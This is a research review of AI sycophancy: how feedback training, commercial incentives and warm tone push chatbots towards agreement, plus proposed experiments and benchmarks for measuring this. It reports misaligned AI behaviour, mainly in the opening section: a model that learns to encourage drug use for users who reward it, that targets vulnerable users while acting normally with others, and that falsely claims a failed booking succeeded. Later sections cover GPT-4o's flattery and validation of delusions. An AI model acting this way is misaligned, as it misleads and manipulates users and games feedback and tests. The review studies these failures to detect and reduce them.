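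Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement for drug use or violence and rewarded it, the model learned to provide it. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs down, so the model learned to claim to have made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. Discouraging the trip involves no flattery or agreement, so a test for sycophancy could easily miss it. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests.

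The behaviour emerged even when only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and behaved normally with everyone else. Good feedback from the other 98 per cent did not prevent this, because a model that can tell users apart can learn a different response for each kind.

The experiment shows that such training can go badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers wrote the simulated feedback to reward bad behaviour, and they made the vulnerable users easy to identify by describing them in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent. Real users give less clear clues, and commercial developers combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with many other signals.

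### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined its signals but still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

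OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

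OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without that signal, which would have tested the claim directly. Some evidence also suggests that the signal was not the whole cause. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. The March version came before the new signal, but OpenAI described thumbs feedback in its first account as a normal part of its training, so earlier versions may have used it in some other way.

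The claim about memory has some independent support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

In a comment collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defends the signal on the grounds that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, since a thumbs down may be a useful warning of errors even if a thumbs up mostly measures pleasure. A developer could in principle use only the thumbs-down ratings, but users also give them to unwelcome corrections.

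### Why the tests missed it

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users who get the new version with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

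Before OpenAI released the update, some of the expert testers whose job was to judge the model's manner said that it felt slightly off, and employees set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against good test results and positive user reactions, and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the new version and mocked its praise for absurd business ideas. The people who complained in public may have differed from the average user, so their reaction doesn't contradict the A/B test. Compliments are also easier to discount when people can see what others were told. Someone may believe high praise for their business plan until they see that a café serving soggy cereal got encouragement too. People in an A/B test don't normally see each other's conversations.

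### What users missed when GPT-4o went away

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back on delusional thinking. Many users called it cold, and thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

The protesters had mixed motives, although the protest is often taken as proof that people want sycophancy. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model, including people who had paid for it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common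 these feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, found a similar mixture. Of roughly 57,400 classifiable posts, about 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. A further 10 per cent were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

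It is also unclear whether people who called GPT-5 cold missed GPT-4o's friendliness or its agreement. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. They conclude that users were wrong to say the newer models had lost their empathy. But they told every model to be warm, which may have removed the difference users noticed. They also tested only a small version of GPT-5, and their own automated platform assigned the scores, most of which were near the top of the scale.

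OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. But the low share suggests that most people either came to accept the newer models or never cared enough to switch back. Because people usually stay with a default, the figure doesn't measure how many would have picked GPT-4o in a side-by-side choice.

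The protests influenced later products. OpenAI said that feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In January 2026, according to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI also made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

Warmth settings let people choose a warmer chatbot without asking for a more agreeable one, but the model may still become more agreeable, depending on how the developer builds the setting. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, steering a model towards a relationship-seeking manner also sharply raised its sycophancy scores. A company could check its warmth setting by giving the model the same mistaken claims at each level and counting how often it corrects them.

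### Liking a reply and coming back

Most of the evidence that people favour agreeable models concerns their immediate preferences. Raters and users who click thumbs up or down usually judge a reply soon after reading it. Cheng and colleagues measured only people's stated intention to return. Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying each of the three chatbots for only a few minutes.

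OpenAI's A/B test is stronger evidence because it recorded whether people came back. But the public knows about the return rates only through employees, and the test can't show whether people would have kept coming back for months. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gives reason to doubt that they would, since participants' preference for the relationship-seeking AI shrank by more than half. The #Keep4o protesters had used GPT-4o long enough to miss it, but they are the users most likely to have stayed attached.

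After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it should help less with mistakes they never discover.

The commercial pressure to bring users back persists. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 OpenAI was treating the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that the product is useful. They do show this, but they also include visits from users who return for approval rather than good advice.

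### Reasons to avoid agreement

Developers also have reasons to make models less agreeable, one of which is that obvious flattery puts people off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The table shows how three kinds of behaviour correlated with trust and with wanting to use the chatbot, in two studies with 586 people in total.

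| Perceived behaviour | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and eagerness to please | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

These are correlations, and people reading someone else's chat don't get the pleasure of being told they are right. But if the pattern also holds for users themselves, developers who follow ratings would tone down the flattery and keep the enthusiasm, with little reason to change how often their chatbots agree. Chatbots could then agree just as often but less noticeably. That would be a poor outcome, since a neutral style did not make sycophantic replies any less convincing in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

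Sycophancy can also damage a company's reputation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users said they believed ChatGPT's agreeableness was a business decision to keep them engaged. People who suspect this have reason to discount everything the chatbot tells them, including its accurate praise. The legal risks are more serious. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

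Business customers have a more direct reason to want corrections. A firm that uses a model to check contracts or computer code bears the cost of every error the model misses, and it can test competing models on cases with known answers before buying one. These incentives should favour accuracy in professional work, where false agreement eventually shows up as a failed program or a lost dispute, but they give much less protection to someone asking for advice about their marriage.

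An incentive to be accurate doesn't always reduce sycophancy. OpenAI went back to the March version of GPT-4o, which it knew was too agreeable, rather than to an earlier one, because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

### Stated aims and actual behaviour

When OpenAI released the April update, its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The policy did little good without a test to enforce it, while part of the training rewarded sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

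Newer models may still have this problem. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, GPT-6-Astra resisted a persistent user much better when told to put accuracy first than by default.

But sycophancy does not seem to be steadily increasing either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a language model rate how flattering different models were and how much they agreed with users, and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. If companies gained users with every increase in agreement, we would expect later models to be more sycophantic. The opposing incentives may be holding the level roughly steady. Sycophancy may also already be about as high as users like, as Naveed and Fain's results on trust suggest. In that case, competition would give developers little reason to add more agreement but would still penalise the first company to remove much of it.

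## How to measure warmth and influence on belief separately

To find out whether a warm tone changes what people believe, researchers have to vary the tone while keeping the AI's answer the same, then record both what people believe and how much they like the AI. The quiz in *The Decision to Verify* came close, since it paired each tone with both right and wrong answers. But participants saw the chatbot's answer alongside each question, so the researchers couldn't tell who had changed their mind.

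### A crossed experiment

A fuller design would use yes-or-no questions, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. Each participant gives an answer and a confidence rating, reads the AI's reply, and then answers again. The software randomly chooses whether the reply is warm or neutral and whether it is right or wrong. Since participants can also start out right or wrong, there are eight combinations, four for each tone:

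| | User starts out right | User starts out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives the right answer | Justified agreement | Honest disagreement |
| AI gives the wrong answer | Mistaken contradiction | False agreement |

This design separates agreement from accuracy. If an experiment includes only users who are wrong, the AI is wrong whenever it agrees with them, so researchers can't tell whether people responded to the agreement or to the error.

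Different comparisons answer different questions:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does warmth increase rapport and trust? | Warm and neutral replies in all four situations |
| Does warmth make people accept errors? | Warm and neutral replies that are wrong |
| Does warmth make corrections easier to accept? | Warm and neutral replies that are right, among people who start out wrong |
| Does warmth matter more when the AI agrees? | The effect of warmth when the AI agrees and when it disagrees |
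| How much does the AI influence people at all? | People who read a neutral reply and people who use no AI |

The warm and neutral replies must make the same claims with the same certainty. A researcher can write the factual part once, then add friendly sentences to one version and neutral sentences of equal length, such as a restatement of the question, to the other. Independent readers should then check each pair for the same claims and certainty, because small changes in tone can alter the content. For example, "I think it's probably just a virus" is gentler than "A virus causes it", but also less certain.

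Researchers can randomly assign the AI's tone and answer, but not what people already believe. People who start out wrong may know less about the subject and so be readier to accept any answer. Comparing people with different starting beliefs therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing people who started with the same one. Researchers could plant a false belief with a misleading leaflet, but people would probably give up a belief they had held for ten minutes more easily than one they had held for years.

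The neutral tone matters because a comparison of warm and cold replies can't show whether warmth raised acceptance or coldness lowered it. The experiments on personal conflicts had the same problem because they compared agreement with disapproval. For questions of opinion or conduct, the design also needs an AI that sets out the considerations without taking a side.

The group without AI shows how many people change their answer just because they get a second chance to think. Suppose that, among people who start out right, 10 per cent switch to the wrong answer without any AI, 30 per cent switch after a neutral AI gives the wrong answer, and 35 per cent switch after a warm AI gives it. The AI's answer then accounts for 20 points and its warmth for another 5. Without the no-AI group, the researchers would attribute all 30 points to the neutral AI.

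An experiment like this needs nearly 400 independent judgements of wrong answers for each tone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40 to 50 per cent. It needs about four times as many to detect that the effect of warmth is 10 points larger in one situation than in another.

### Two ways a warm model can do harm

A warm model may be wrong more often, and people may also accept its errors more often. The share of answers that are both wrong and accepted is the error rate multiplied by the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Here is an invented case:

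| Model | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that users accept | Accepted errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Warm | 27% | 50% | 13.5% |

Accepted errors rise by more than two thirds, although the error rate and the acceptance rate each rise by only about a third or less. Accepted errors would have been 10.8 per cent if only the error rate had changed, and 10 per cent if only the acceptance rate had changed. A company that tested only its model's accuracy, or only its users' reactions, would miss much of the increase.

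The acceptance rate has to come from the situations in which the model makes mistakes. Suppose half of the warm model's users are calm and half are upset. The model gets 10 per cent of the calm users' questions wrong, and they accept 30 per cent of those errors. It gets 44 per cent of the upset users' questions wrong, and they accept 70 per cent of those errors. Multiplying the average error rate of 27 per cent by the average acceptance rate of 50 per cent gives 13.5 per cent, but accepted errors make up 16.9 per cent of all answers. This could easily happen in practice, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth fine-tuning reduced accuracy most when users were sad, which standard tests would miss.

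Researchers could find out whether tone or content does more harm in a real pair of models, one warm and one neutral, by swapping their tones. They would collect answers from both, rewrite the warm model's answers neutrally and the neutral model's warmly, and show people all four sets. Comparing sets with the same content would show the effect of tone, and comparing sets with the same tone would show the effect of content.

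### Readier to accept, or worse at judging?

In another invented experiment, people accept 80 per cent of a neutral model's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. With a warm model, they accept 88 per cent of the right answers and 55 per cent of the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates narrows from 40 percentage points to 33, so warmth seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

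Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less plausible, that right answers seem more plausible on average, and that the user accepts any answer above a certain cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting answers.

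If H is the share of right answers that people accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the neutral model, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. The results for both models are:

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
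|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Warm | 88% | 55% | 1.05 | −0.65 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, while the bias towards acceptance more than doubles. Warmth has made people more willing to accept any answer, but not much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with this, warmth multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 for right and wrong answers alike. The results of Yazan and colleagues' quiz also look like a shift in bias, although their estimates were imprecise.

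The two problems need different remedies. If people have become too ready to accept answers, a warning might make them more careful, though they would also reject more right answers. If they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, they need better evidence, such as a source they can check.

With these figures, the warm tone leads to more correct decisions if fewer than about 35 per cent of the model's answers are wrong. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but accepting a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than rejecting several right ones.

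Pooling everyone's answers before estimating sensitivity and bias can distort both measures, because some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing. Researchers should instead estimate them for each person within a single statistical model.

### Measuring tone in text

Human raters can judge the tone of a few hundred replies, but a developer may need to check many thousands. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, developed an automatic measure of how human-like a text sounds, called HumT. It works as follows:

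1. Take the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Put "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of it, making three versions.
3. Use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable each version is.
4. Add the probabilities for "He said" and "She said", divide by the probability for "It said", and take the logarithm.

A positive score means the text sounds more like something a person would say. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it.

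SocioT, a related set of measures, uses other opening words. Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth with one of these measures, which compares openings that refer to friends with openings that refer to strangers. Four annotators who labelled samples of text agreed well about which sounded human-like and moderately about which sounded warm. The automatic scores were significantly related to their labels.

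The researchers then applied the measures to five datasets in which people had chosen between replies. On average, people preferred replies that sounded less human-like and less warm. The differences were small. In the dataset with the largest gap, the preferred replies scored about 4 per cent lower on human-likeness. For greetings, people may have preferred the more human-like replies.

The preferred replies may also have been better in other ways. For example, when one person asked a model how old it was, the rejected reply was "i am 30 years old". To test tone more directly, the researchers trained a small model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like version for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people don't much mind a less human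 tone, though it isn't evidence that they dislike a human one.

HumT is a poor proxy for warmth. Its scores correlated strongly with social closeness (0.87) but only moderately with warmth (0.45). Neither HumT nor SocioT measures whether a friendly remark suits the situation, or rapport, which depends on the user. Both score only the first 300 characters, so a kind closing line in a long reply doesn't affect the score.

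### ELEPHANT and its human baseline

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for social sycophancy. It is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to have in a social interaction. A model can protect a user's face by validating their feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting their framing of the problem. A language model labels whether each reply does each of these things.

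The score is the model's rate minus the rate for human replies to the same prompts. These are the averages for 11 models on everyday advice questions:

| Behaviour | Models | Humans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

A score of zero therefore means only that a model affirms users as often as people do when answering strangers online. Meng's objection to the human baseline applies too, since friends would probably offer more sympathy than strangers.

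ELEPHANT also has a moral test that doesn't need human replies for comparison. The researchers took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which the community had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. A model that judges consistently should not clear both narrators. On average, the models cleared both in 48 per cent of pairs, from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

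Clearing both sides may reflect leniency as well as flattery of the user. The researchers also rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. The rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40 to 35 per cent for GPT-4o and from 68 to 64 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and it rose by one percentage point for a larger Llama model. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, the rate should have fallen much further. They may tend to avoid blaming anyone, or they may adopt the slant of whichever account they receive.

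The validation score causes a more serious problem for research on warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote pairs of equally warm replies that reached opposite conclusions, and ELEPHANT's validation label flagged both. They also produced replies designed to score low on all three behaviours. These passed ELEPHANT, but most failed to respond properly to what the user had shared. A researcher who used the validation score to test whether warmth leads to sycophancy would find a link that was partly built into the measure.

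People seem to prefer replies that validate them but sound less warm. In three preference datasets, the preferred replies to advice questions validated the user 38 per cent of the time, and the rejected ones 33 per cent. In the same datasets, people preferred replies that sounded less warm, but that result covers all kinds of questions, so the comparison is loose. People may want a reply to take their feelings seriously without sounding chatty.

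Results can also depend on how researchers access the model. Most tests send prompts through a programming interface, while most users type into an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts ELEPHANT to compare the two and finds that social sycophancy differs between them.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

Using a single sycophancy score assumes that agreement and flattery go together. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this inside several models, using simple sums and facts that the models demonstrably knew. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and over examples that did not. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, which they used as Kirk and colleagues did.

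In Qwen3-30B, steering towards false agreement changed its frequency by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, while the largest effect on either praise or justified agreement averaged about 1 point. Steering towards praise was also selective, though less so in a small Llama model, where it changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8. Justified and false agreement looked almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B but differed in later ones.

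This last result is harder to interpret than the one for praise, because the claim was always true when agreement was justified and always false when it wasn't. The model may have been representing only whether the claim was true. The praise was also artificial, because the researchers added sentences such as "That was such an insightful question." They did not test sympathy or general friendliness.

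The experiment shows that praise and false agreement can change separately, but ordinary training may still change both. The researchers note that a direction taken from mixed examples can shift several behaviours at once. That may be why Kirk and colleagues' steering also made their model more sycophantic. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which a direction that detected sycophancy had limited success in steering it, so detecting a pattern doesn't guarantee control over it.

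Praise needs its own measure. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) counted only praise beyond what the user deserved, given the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but not an engineer who does the same. GPT-5.4 gave excessive praise in 15 per cent of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12 per cent. On moral questions, the figures were 54 and 42 per cent, perhaps because nobody can mark such answers simply right or wrong.

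Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which praise was excessive, so the exact rates depend partly on taste. The measure also doesn't penalize too little praise, so a model that never encouraged anyone would get a perfect score.

### Rankings adjusted for style

Developers often rank models by how often people prefer their replies, and a pleasant tone can raise a model's position without making its answers better. A style-adjusted ranking estimates how much the tone contributed and removes it. To do this, researchers can add a term for warmth to the Bradley-Terry formula:

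P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(qA - qB + γ(wA - wB)))

Here *w* is a reply's warmth, perhaps from an automatic measure like SocioT, γ is how much raters reward warmth, and *q* is the score for everything else. Suppose raters prefer model A to model B 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a total score gap of 0.41. If A's replies are one unit warmer and γ is 0.3, warmth accounts for 0.3 of that gap. If the replies were equally warm, raters would prefer A only about 53 per cent of the time.

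γ is hard to estimate because warmer replies may also agree with the user more. If the formula has no term for agreement, the estimated effect of warmth will include the appeal of agreement. Researchers could avoid this by having people compare warm and neutral versions of the same reply. The adjustment also treats warmth as a distraction, although a grieving person may have good reason to prefer a kinder answer. Even a well-adjusted ranking measures only what people like, which may differ from what influences their beliefs.

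### Tests that penalise needless disagreement

A test that counts only how often a model gives in to pressure can reward stubbornness. Suppose model A changes its answer in 90 per cent of cases when the user's objection is right and in 60 per cent when it is wrong, while model B does so in 60 and 20 per cent. Model A gives in to wrong objections three times as often, but the two models are about equally good at telling right objections from wrong ones (d′ is 1.03 for A and 1.09 for B). Model B is mostly less willing to change its answer.

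Sinha (2026) measured both abilities in *SycoBench-600* and found that a model that is willing to update does not necessarily update selectively. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also examines the risk that training against sycophancy makes a model stubborn.

Reply length also affects the measurement. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no room to finish reasoning, giving in and correcting themselves behaved like a single tendency to change the answer. With enough room, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. A benchmark that requires one-word answers may therefore make models look more sycophantic than they are in normal use.

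Some benchmarks treat good and bad changes of answer alike. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted a change from a wrong answer to a right one as "progressive" sycophancy and included it in the overall rate. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of this test on 400 questions, using the strongest objection, which included an invented citation. GPT-4o, as the grader, flagged 93 replies, about half of which were changes from wrong to right. A newer model flagged only 40 of the same replies, so much of the apparent sycophancy was grading error.

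The wording of the objection could also affect the results. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), each benchmark fixes the number of objections, their content and whether they include another answer. A model may keep its answer after a bare "Are you sure?" but change it when the user suggests an alternative, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, FIGS, includes 55 scenarios in which the user presents new evidence, and it counts a refusal to change position as a failure. None of the eight models they tested failed this way. Current models may be good at accepting evidence, or the scenarios may be too easy. Either way, the benchmark hasn't yet shown which models are too stubborn.

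### What short tests miss

Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures they identified came after the model's first reply. A benchmark that scores only one reply, as ELEPHANT does, would miss such failures. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* cites research in which long conversations had different effects on two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with users and adopting their perspective.

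Each FIGS conversation has only five user messages and five replies, and another language model plays the user, so the benchmark can't show how a model behaves after weeks of use or whether a real person would have believed the model. Researchers would have to run the crossed experiment over a longer period to find out.

Researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral chatbot for a month, then put the test questions in the first session for half of each group and in the last session for the other half. Each person should take the test only once, because someone who noticed an error on the first day might be on guard for the rest of the month. Comparing warmth's effect on acceptance in the first and last sessions would show whether it grew with use or wore off, as much of the appeal of relationship-seeking AI did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The questions would have to be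 harmless, since the researchers would be deliberately misleading people who had had a month to become attached to the chatbot.
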